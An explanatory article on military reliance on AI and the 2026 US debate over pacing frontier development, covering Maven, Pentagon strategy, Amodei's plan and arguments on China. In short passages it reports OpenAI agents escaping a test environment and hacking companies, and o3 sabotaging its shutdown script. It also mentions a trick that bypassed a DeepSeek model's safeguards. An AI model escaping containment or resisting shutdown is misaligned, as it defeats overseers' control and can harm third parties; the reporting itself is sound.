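# Military dependence on AI and the national security costs of slowing its development

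## What military AI is, and what slowing AI could mean

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that once required human perception or judgement, such as picking a vehicle out of drone footage, ranking targets, summarising intercepted messages or finding a flaw in a computer network. Since September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies have called for slower development of the most capable systems. President Donald Trump's administration has refused, arguing that the United States is in a race with China and must stay ahead.

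Much of this dispute depends on two loosely defined terms. "Military AI" covers systems as different as the software that steers a drone and the language model that drafts an intelligence summary. "Slowing" can mean anything from a two-week wait inside one company to a worldwide halt.

### Models, chips and who builds them

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question or a picture into an output. During training, a developer runs enormous amounts of text, code or images through the model and keeps adjusting the parameters so that its predictions improve. Training the largest models takes many thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less processing per request, though the total grows large when millions of people send requests. Compute is the processing power used for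 training and inference. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

A model's parameters can stay fixed after training, so a copy on a military network keeps working even if its maker never trains another model. Many of the same chips can both train models and run them, so a company has to choose how much of its compute serves customers and how much goes into research on the next model. Several proposals for slowing AI would affect how companies make that choice.

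Cost is the main reason why commercial companies, and not defence laboratories, build frontier models. Each step up in ability takes a multiple of the compute behind the last one, as the newsletter ChinaTalk points out in an analysis of what an American slowdown would do to Chinese AI. Companies can spread that outlay over consumers, businesses and governments; a defence laboratory would carry the whole bill for one customer. The raw material is largely civilian as well. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, learn from web text, books and code, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

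In 2025 the Pentagon contracted for $800 million of work from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI together, according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI. Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models, called Claude, on classified American networks, through a partnership with the data company Palantir announced in November 2024. According to CSIS, SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since reached agreements to do the same. Any rule that slows these companies therefore affects the military too, at least in the work it does with their models.

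### Four kinds of military AI

Recognition and guidance software is the military AI most directly involved in using weapons. Developers train a computer-vision model on labelled pictures of objects such as launchers or armoured vehicles, and the model then marks likely matches in new images. This is useful because satellites collect far more images than people can review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Guidance software on a drone follows a marked object from frame to frame and steers towards it, which can let the drone finish an attack after jamming has cut its radio link. If the drone, once activated, also selects the target without further human action, it is an autonomous weapon. Such software has to fit on a small processor with limited power, so it generally uses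 small, specialised models.

Decision-support systems gather data and propose options while a human decides. The best-known is the Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting and planning platform. The platform, built by Palantir, grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A user picks a detected target on the map, and the software uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user then orders the strike and watches the result in the same program, whereas staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine. Such tools also support collateral damage estimates and post-strike assessments, according to RUSI. Most of this relies on data integration, vision models and ranking algorithms and does not need a frontier model, though Maven now contains one.

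That component belongs to a different kind of military AI, the general-purpose language model used by staff officers and analysts. Inside Maven, it answers questions in ordinary language, looks for patterns across thousands of detections and suggests courses of action. It also helps with paperwork, such as working out which intelligence the rules allow an ally to see. Elsewhere, armed forces may use language software to sift intercepted communications in several languages. These tools run on frontier models, and Claude has supplied Maven's language functions so far. An anonymous official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handled the programme's imagery work, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. That is weak evidence for either figure, but if both are roughly right, the larger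 gain came from computer vision, which depends less on frontier models.

Military dependence on frontier models is clearest in cyber operations. A model that is good at programming can search code for flaws and help either patch or exploit them. Senior officials at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, argued in 2026 that finding and patching vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the newspaper report *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). The agency was also testing whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks. A newer model may find a flaw that an older one missed, so defenders have to worry about which side gets the newer model first.

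A slowdown at the frontier companies would thus most affect cyber work and the next generation of staff tools. Maven would keep its maps, data feeds and current language model, but a better model would arrive later. The direct effect on drone software would be small. Indirectly, slower progress in coding models could slow software development for every weapon, since programmers everywhere now use AI to write code. It is unclear how far that holds inside the Pentagon. CSIS found no public confirmation that AI agents write Maven's code, only remarks by the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, suggesting that officials were at least considering it.

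### Five things that people call slowing

The companies that want to go slower have not agreed on what that means. Leicht and Singer, two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, observe in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026) that the industry has no standard for "paced" research. A standard could be based on what models can do, how companies divide their compute, or something else. Here, pacing means deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to use existing models. Of the five measures, only limits on research compute and on automated research fit this definition.

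A cap on research compute is the simplest kind of slowdown to picture. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, sets out one version. Each frontier company would have to spend at least 70% of its compute serving outside customers and 25% on safety research whose results it publishes. That leaves 5% for making models more capable, so most experiments and large training runs would stop. Companies would keep selling existing models, and armed forces that buy access would presumably have more computing power available to them than before. Raising the minimum share for outside customers to 100% would pause frontier training entirely. Some progress would continue even then, because companies could still make existing models cheaper to run and stockpile training data for when the rule ends. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would rather not limit compute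 at all. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants an agency to block the training or deployment of models that pass set thresholds of ability without matching gains in safety, but he gives no values for the thresholds.

Other proposals restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, rather than restricting compute. They respond to concern about recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a stronger successor until humans are no longer involved. AI Futures Project would let companies use a model for such research only once perhaps nine months had passed since it finished training. Amodei's proposed law would set an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for a much more capable model, with an exemption for safety work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself is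 adopting a 14-day wait. Companies could still train models, sell them and do human-led research while they waited to use the newest model to help build the next one. An army could therefore, in principle, use a model on intelligence reports before its developer was allowed to use it to automate AI research.

How much this would slow AI development depends on how much automated research speeds it up. If the speedup is small, waiting would sacrifice little progress, so the AI Futures Project thinks sceptics might accept it. If the speedup is large, waiting would sacrifice more, but the progress that remains would also be faster. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, expects that even "paced" research might improve models much faster than today. IFP proposes thresholds for the riskiest automated research. A company that crossed one would move people and compute into safety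 work and into spreading existing models more widely. Spreading existing models might help a military that has yet to absorb the ones it already has.

Delays to release address a different concern, the safety of each model once outsiders can use it. The company holds back a finished model for testing while training and internal use continue. ChinaTalk does not count this as pacing, because abilities grow as fast as before. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops frontier models, made the same distinction in September, saying that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The government opposes a slowdown but has already caused delays of this kind. In 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply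 with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its abilities similar, according to Fortune (2026). Whether a delay sets the military back depends on whether its own agencies get the model early.

Restrictions on military use stop certain uses of AI while development continues at full speed. After Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping on 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that AI makes. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him treating this as separate from the race, in which "we must stay ahead". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI). Mark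 Kelly, a Democratic senator, has introduced two bills on human accountability and skills in AI-assisted warfare, but Congress has passed neither. A ban on autonomous strikes would cover drone software that no compute cap affects, but it would not cover the NSA's search for network flaws.

The strongest form of slowdown would be an international halt, in which every participating country would stop training models above some level of ability. Existing models, and the weapons and planning systems that use them, would keep running unless the agreement also covered them. Neither Washington nor Beijing supports a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls even a pause "both infeasible and undesirable," arguing that authoritarian states must not build the technology first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders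 and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI, but their bill would be American law and wouldn't commit other countries to stop. A halt among rivals also needs verification, meaning inspections or technical checks that each party keeps to the limit, and the methods are still immature.

### How the question became urgent in 2026

Early in 2026 the United States went to war with Iran, and US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks by themselves, had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). That month more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a statement urging Washington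 to back an international effort to build the tools for pacing, but they did not ask for a stop (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed him. By 15 September Trump had rejected the idea (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026), and China's foreign ministry had dismissed it as "fearmongering". On 29 September six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits, which creates no enforceable federal requirement, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. On 19 November Trump told Pacific leaders that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). Amodei replied on 30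 November with his outline of a law, and said that Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's training from November to January.

Supporters of faster AI development, including the administration, argue that American security depends on having better models than China and that any slowdown gives up some of that lead. Advocates of restraint answer that models their developers cannot control are themselves a security threat, and that the United States' lead is large enough to give some up to reduce that threat. Others think both sides overestimate the importance of having the most advanced models, because the advantage in war goes to the military that best integrates the technology it already has.

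## The case for accelerating

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's top AI official, rejected calls for a slowdown on 23 September 2026, hours before the Chinese leader Xi Jinping was due in the United States for talks. "Unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach," he said, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The phrase dates from the Cold War, when it meant giving up one's own nuclear weapons while the other side kept theirs. Applied to AI, it implies that the American lead in frontier models is part of the country's arsenal, and that a company that slows its research gives away something the country needs for its defence.

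Officials usually make this argument in a sentence or two. Written out in full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI decides how fast, and on what scale, armed forces can operate.
2. The American lead over China is short.
3. If the United States loses its lead, it may not get it back.
4. China would not slow down in return.
5. Therefore American restraint transfers power to a rival.

All four premises are empirical. Evidence from current wars and models can test the claims about speed and the size of the lead. The claims about recovery and China's response are forecasts, so the evidence for them is indirect. The conclusion also depends on the value judgement that a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one. Few participants in the American debate dispute that judgement, and Amodei, who wants to slow down, shares it. Siskind (2026), in *China's Sputnik moment*, compares a Chinese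 AI model to the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957, because an adversary that does not share American freedoms or laws would have trained the model.

### Speed and scale

Suppose a mobile missile launcher stays in one place for an hour. If a staff needs two hours to find it, choose a weapon and get approval, the launcher will be gone. If software cuts the process to 30 minutes, the strike becomes possible, and the same staff can work through about four times as many targets in a day. Supporters can point to the strikes that Maven supported on the first day of the war with Iran. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) concludes from that campaign that AI is now "at the heart of American warfighting". The number of targets hit that day doesn't show how much AI contributed, since it also depends on earlier planning and on how many aircraft and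 missiles were within range.

Air Force Secretary Troy Meink wants at least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that take over many missions of crewed fighters, and 500 of a much cheaper uncrewed type, both by 2032, according to ExecutiveGov's *Troy Meink on Air Force's Crewed-Uncrewed Force Design*. He also wants special operations forces to be able to use thousands of autonomous one-way attack weapons. A force of that size would be hard to run with a human pilot for every aircraft, so it needs software that can do much of the flying.

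The fullest official statement of the first premise is the AI Acceleration Strategy, a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. It commits the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, to becoming an "AI-first" fighting force. Hegseth describes military AI as a race for the foreseeable future and concludes that "speed wins". He wants staff to design plans and procedures as if today's AI had existed from the start, rather than just add AI to old ones. Officials will review the funding of exercises that do not meaningfully use AI or autonomous systems.

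The strategy begins with seven projects. In Agent Network, developers build AI agents for battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. In Swarm Forge, elite units work with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI and against it. Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". GenAI.mil gives the department's three million military and civilian staff access to commercial frontier models. Each project has one accountable leader, who reports progress every month.

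To keep the projects moving, Hegseth set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech reported on the site of the Air Force's Air University, he said that the department now treats barriers to data sharing, testing, contracting and the approval of software for military networks as "operational risks". An official who refuses the AI office's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal. The reasoning is that a slow approval can lead to deaths, just as a late delivery of ammunition can, so the official who causes the delay should have to defend it.

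The 30-day rule ties the armed forces to the frontier more closely than any other part of the strategy. Hegseth wants the newest models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying models. If a company releases a better model every three months and the Pentagon takes a year to approve each one, its staff are always about four releases behind. At 30 days they are at most one behind, though there is also less time for testing. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in a statement quoted by ExecutiveGov that the department would "match the velocity of America's AI industry".

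Slowing AI development would weaken the plan in Hegseth's memo by giving the Pentagon fewer new models to field. The Pentagon could still field existing models faster, which is most of what the plan calls for. The memo therefore makes a stronger case for rapid adoption than for rapid frontier research. It supports rapid research only if newer models keep bringing military benefits that the Pentagon could not get by using older ones better.

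Evidence of those benefits is still thin. Stanley said that about 80,000 people in the department used AI before GenAI.mil opened and that up to two million a week now do, about two-thirds of the staff. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a similar figure. Use has grown very fast, but these figures don't measure what people gain from the tools. In the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*, a Pentagon official described staff who had cut work from months to days, but he called these reports anecdotes.

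### A short lead that might not come back

The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* collects estimates that the United States leads in AI by roughly three to seven months, meaning that its best models appear that long before equally capable models from a rival. The article also reports that US intelligence agencies, in their annual threat assessment published on 18 March 2026, judged China the most capable competitor in AI and concluded that it aims to replace the United States as the global leader by 2030.

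Officials sound confident about the American lead in AI but also want to protect it, and these positions do not fit together easily. Stanley said of American technology companies, "It's going to stay ahead." On 21 May, Trump called off the signing of an order on AI, saying that the United States was leading China and everybody else and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", as *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) reports. The case against slowing is strongest if the lead is fragile, because companies that are sure to stay ahead could lose a few weeks and still be in front.

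Meink put more weight on the danger of losing the AI race. In September he told Politico that winning it was probably among the country's most important military and economic tasks, and that the United States must not lose, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava. In his foreword to the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, he calls carrying out the strategy "not optional" if the service is to keep its dominance in air and space.

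A lost lead in military AI might be permanent. Hegseth's memo suggests one reason. Troops use a system and report problems within days, and developers send out an improved version before the enemy has adapted to the last one. The military that starts earlier collects more experience and combat data, which help it improve the next system. Recursive self-improvement could similarly turn a small lead in the models themselves into a large one.

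Another reason to accelerate is that the United States and its allies control much of the equipment needed to make advanced chips, an advantage that may not last. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg 2026), a July paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank in Virginia, cites estimates that this advantage has a half-life of five to ten years. On that view, the United States has to use its advantage before it expires. A year of slow research now would do more harm than a year of slow research after China has built its own supply chain, because by then the United States would have less of an advantage to waste.

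Siskind's comparison with Sputnik also suggests that a lost lead may not be permanent, since the United States was behind in space in 1957 and landed people on the Moon twelve years later. China's progress shows that followers can catch up in AI. Dodge and Hochberg think that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained its R1 model on the outputs of Western models. This technique, called distillation, copies another model's abilities at lower cost. If China took the lead, American companies could in principle distill its best models, but only if China let outsiders use them.

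Trump's answer to the risk of losing the lead is to protect it and exploit it at the same time. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June, sets out to secure a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary. Its policy has four pillars:

- Adoption means making the most advanced frontier models widely available to national security staff "without delay".
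- Adaptation means using commercial or open-source AI from many suppliers where it fits the task, and customising or building systems where it does not.
- Assurance means making sure that systems are reliable, secure and controllable.
- Accountability means keeping commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use, including respect for privacy and free speech.

Most of the orders that follow concern speed and capacity. Agencies had 120 days to change their procurement so they could adopt the newest models from several vendors, and 90 days to plan more secure computing centres. Trump also told them to help AI companies defend against distillation and other theft. That would extend the American lead even without faster research, because the lead also depends on how quickly rivals can copy American models.

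### Why China would not reciprocate

Dodge and Hochberg mainly aim to show that the United States would be disarming alone even if it and China both signed a treaty to slow AI development. They argue that American courts and agencies would enforce the treaty against American companies, whereas the Chinese Communist Party stands above the law in China and could let its developers ignore it.

They base this prediction on China's past conduct. In their account, Beijing has taken the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to block their enforcement at home. They also cite Soviet breaches of arms control treaties. This history is a reasonable basis for distrust, but they also state as fact that Beijing "intends to cheat", for which they give no direct evidence.

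Dodge and Hochberg also argue that China gains when everyone else slows, because it is behind in frontier models and in the hardware that runs them. This argument would apply even if China intended to keep its word. They are right about a ceiling on capability, and about any slowdown that China evades, but not about one in which both sides slow in proportion. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, both countries have been advancing at the same speed, and they agree never to train anything more capable than today's best American model. American progress stops at once, while Chinese developers keep going for six months until they reach the same ceiling, which eliminates the American lead. If both countries halve their speed instead, China needs twelve months to reach today's American level, so the American lead doubles in calendar time while the gap in ability stays the same.

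They do not think anyone could tell whether China was keeping to a limit. Inspectors can count missiles, but a general-purpose model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, they point out, with no visible change in between. The inputs that matter are computing time, model parameters, engineers and electricity, and they consider none of these open to inspection. This is the boldest part of their case, since data centres and chips are physical objects, and they do not examine any specific proposal for monitoring them. According to a note at the end of the paper, Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, and the two authors edited it.

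Dodge and Hochberg also see Premier Li Qiang's July 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization as an attempt to write rules that delay the leader in AI and spread its technology to China. China's public dismissal of Amodei's proposal is a more direct sign that it would not join a slowdown, although a government may publicly reject an idea and later negotiate over it.

Instead of a treaty, advocates of acceleration recommend denying China the inputs it needs, including chips, cloud access, software and skilled people. This doesn't require China's consent, but it does require enforcement, which they admit is poor. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review of tenders found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to such chips through cloud services. If enforcement is this weak, the United States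 cannot count on the controls to preserve its lead and has a greater need for fast research at home.

### From the premises to the conclusion

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion needs one more assumption, that moving fast does less damage to American security than falling behind. Hegseth makes this assumption in his memo, where he tells the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. Hegseth gives no estimate of either risk. He tells officials to weigh such trade-offs as if the country were at war, when a commander may accept an unreliable weapon because having none would be worse.

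Some officials avoid the trade-off by denying that the danger is serious. When a former Anthropic researcher warned that AI could kill everyone by 2030, Michael attributed the warning to fear of data centres and "fear of change", according to The Next Web (2026). Trump has called opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" and said that China would benefit from American restrictions. He thinks advanced AI will stay under human control. Not everyone in the armed forces agrees. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reports on officers who want more care and names Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command.

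Dodge and Hochberg give a more serious answer because they accept that the models may be hard to control. They cite tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. Dodge and Hochberg still want the United States to go as fast as possible, because "the best counter for a sophisticated AI is a better one". If China will build dangerous systems whatever Americans do, slowing down leaves the United States facing the same danger with weaker defences.

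This is probably the best reply to those who want to slow down for safety's sake, and it applies particularly well to defensive cyber work, such as the NSA's use of Mythos. But the reply depends on the United States being able to control the better model it builds for defence. If stronger models behave as o3 did, a faster programme could leave the country facing danger from its own models as well as from China.

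### The safeguards the administration accepts

Trump and his officials accept some rules. In NSPM-11, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons, and defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to produce standard methods for testing AI. He also told agencies to prioritise research on making AI reliable and controllable. Critics doubt that this will restrain anyone. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from governance to fast adoption, and *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's promises on civil liberties as "lip service".

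Outside the armed forces, the main safeguard is an executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, which commits the government to working with companies to protect networks from AI-enabled attacks. Under it, officials ask developers for a month's access to advanced models before release. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A consultant cited by PPC Land says Trump put off signing that draft after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former AI adviser. Fortune reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final order.

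The administration accepts voluntary reviews of this kind because they delay releases but not research, so they do little to reduce the US lead, and they give the government an early look at what a model can do. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the reviews work. In September, a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework, which was still confidential, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

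The White House accord of 29 September follows the same pattern. The government cannot enforce it, but the accord could still reduce the danger if auditors find problems and companies fix them. It sets no limit on how fast the companies may develop AI, which appeals to an administration that fears losing the race.

The Pentagon's safeguards also need people to apply them. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a finding by Congress's auditors that the office in charge of responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. The Barrier Removal Board can waive any testing rule that exists only as department policy.

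## The case for restraint

Advocates of restraint reject Hegseth's judgement that moving too slowly is the greater risk, but they disagree about what the United States should do. Some see the race itself as the main danger and want the competing powers to agree on limits. Others, above all Amodei, want the United States to stay ahead of China and use part of its lead to work on safety. Both groups talk about slowing down, but they would treat China in nearly opposite ways.

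### The race as the danger

If developers lose control of a very capable AI system, the damage may spread beyond the country that built it. An American victory in the race would then protect nobody, so some people want Washington and Beijing to slow down together. The Korea Times opinion article *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years. That is one expert's judgement, but even a much smaller chance would be a serious threat to national security.

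*Pacing the Frontier*, a July letter from employees of frontier AI companies, cautiously supports restraint. The blogger thezvi describes it in *The Pacing of the Frontier* as a call to prepare for a possible slowdown, and people argued afterwards about whether even preparing made sense. A signatory could think it is too early to slow down and still want ways to check compliance with an agreement to be ready in time.

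Senator Sanders's bill of 23 September goes much further. Its permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI would apply only in the United States, so the charge of unilateral disarmament applies to it more than to most other proposals. A supporter could answer that the United States loses nothing by giving up a system that nobody can control. But if Chinese developers learned to control one, the ban would stop American companies from matching it.

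The Korea Times article suggests a route to a joint agreement. Companies would begin with voluntary pledges, and governments would later turn these into binding rules with an international body to enforce them. A slowdown would come early, to buy time to build checks against secret development, independent tests for dangerous abilities, and shared monitoring of incidents with procedures for a crisis. The plan's weakness is that if the slowdown comes before the checks, each country has to trust the other in the meantime, which is when Dodge and Hochberg would expect China to cheat.

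The Korea Times cites as a precedent the November 2024 agreement between Washington and Beijing not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. The agreement shows that rivals can accept some limits. It is weaker evidence that they would agree to slow AI development, because both governments want better AI, and neither was likely to want a machine making nuclear decisions anyway.

### Abiri's argument against deregulation

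In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues in more detail that racing defeats its own purpose. He examines the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He accepts that AI matters to national security, but argues that dropping the rules would make a country more secure only if the extra speed produced a lasting lead, the rules held companies back, and racing ahead without them made the country safer overall. He thinks all three assumptions are false.

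He argues that a lead would not last, citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. A country that scraps its safety rules for such a brief advantage has made a bad trade. The figure probably overstates how fast the lead is disappearing, because a small difference in test scores can still represent months of work, and estimates from 2026 put the United States three to seven months ahead. Fast catching up is also a problem for anyone who wants to slow down, because if China can close a gap in months, the United States could lose its lead just as quickly by pausing.

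Abiri argues that clear rules need not hold companies back, because they reduce uncertainty, and that companies report smoother development under well-designed ones. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation, including a review that found its effects on competitiveness are generally small. He also credits environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. His argument is plausible for AI rules that require testing or reporting, but not for pacing, which is meant to slow companies down. A company under the AI Futures Project's compute cap will improve its models more slowly however well officials write the rule.

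Abiri then looks at security over three periods, a framework he takes from Amodei's testimony to the Senate in 2023:

- In the near term, he expects deregulation to leave countries more exposed to cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation.
- In the medium term, he expects AI to help small groups make biological weapons.
- In the long term, he fears that competitors will rush to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, before anyone can control it.

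He says that in each period deregulation removes a defence, such as labels on AI-generated material, tests of models, or screening of synthetic DNA orders.

Abiri's view of how fast AI spreads creates a problem for some of these defences. If rivals can copy a capability within months, American rules for American models will not keep it from terrorists for long, because a developer elsewhere can publish an open-weight model without safeguards. DNA screening would still work, because the buyer needs the DNA whichever model gave the advice. Rules for models would work only if other countries adopted them too, and Abiri does not expect agreement to be easy, since he thinks the race has so far reduced international coordination to "toothless declarations of principle". He makes a good case for keeping safety rules during a race, but a weaker one that a country can safely slow down.

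### Amodei's plan to spend the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wants the United States to stay in the AI race but gives two reasons for slowing down. AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face convinced him that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage. He thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so developers could not have used the time well. He compares studying the risks of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

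An Anthropic co-founder wants to pace AI development to gain time to run companies more carefully, align models with human values, study what happens inside them and test them for longer, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Countries and companies need not take the plan's three steps strictly in order.

*Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company would give a team of outsiders the kind of access that employees have. The team, which might come from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, examine how it trains its models and report incidents. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks for similar reasons. Evaluators don't slow development by themselves, but without them a company that agreed to slow down could not tell whether its competitors were doing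 the same. Anthropic committed to this step at once, and Amodei says in his November essay that it has begun working with evaluators.

*Coordination among democracies.* Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress. Rivals who agree to hold back a product may be acting as a cartel under competition law, so the plan includes an antitrust waiver, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* Amodei also wants legislation, but he expects it to take time and asks companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime.

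Under global coordination, the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei describes four levels of ambition, from lowest to highest: a ban on certain dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; testing for acute risks and a global standards body; a speed limit on recursive self-improvement; and a broad slowdown or pause. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei's test for choosing among them is whether an agreement has strong verification or is narrow enough that a cheat would not gain an existential military advantage. A general slowdown would need strong verification because a country that cheated might gain a decisive lead. A ban on AI-designed biological weapons could pass the test without perfect inspection, since breaking it would not let a country overtake everyone else in AI.

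Under the plan, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead until China agrees to slow down too. If American companies slow down more than that, Kumari explains, Amodei expects Chinese projects to pass them and create a serious risk to national security. Because the lead gives democracies room to slow down, he wants to keep it "as large as possible", as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

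The size of the American lead limits how much American companies can slow down. If they are six months ahead and Chinese companies keep advancing at their present speed, the Americans can fall at most six months behind their own schedule before China draws level. Amodei wants a year or two, which is more than any of the three-to-seven-month estimates would allow. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that slowing would reduce the lead by less than this calculation suggests, because Chinese companies learn from American models. Even so, Amodei's plan would be much safer with a larger lead.

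### Why this plan needs tighter export controls

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published four months before Amodei's essay, explains where a larger lead could come from, though it does not propose slowing down. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have the talent to keep up but not the chips, and cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

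According to Anthropic, Chinese developers stay close by getting around the restrictions in two ways. They smuggle American chips into China or use them remotely in foreign data centres, which American export law allows because it covers the sale of chips but not their use from abroad. They also open thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill American models. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close the remote-access loophole, but the Senate had not passed the bill when the paper appeared in May. Anthropic estimates that stopping both practices could secure the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months, the same amount of time that Amodei later wanted for safety work.

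The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has closed the loopholes, and China will not have a model as good as the latest American one until 2029 or 2030. American cyber specialists use the time to secure their networks, and Washington has more leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on safety. In the other, the loopholes remain and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China deploys its models faster in its economy and armed forces, and its military hackers get further into American infrastructure.

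Anthropic argues that the lead helps safety because a close race gives companies a reason to skip tests and makes governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The company also doubts that Chinese developers would be as careful if they were ahead. It reports that only three of thirteen leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of the previous year. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

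However, a large lead over China does not remove the competitive pressure between American companies. Alberto points out in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier. Each one's closest rival is therefore American. Export controls do nothing about that race, and the companies could use a two-year lead over China to compete even harder with each other. Without the coordination among democracies that Amodei added in September, nothing in the 2028 scenarios would make anyone use the lead to improve safety.

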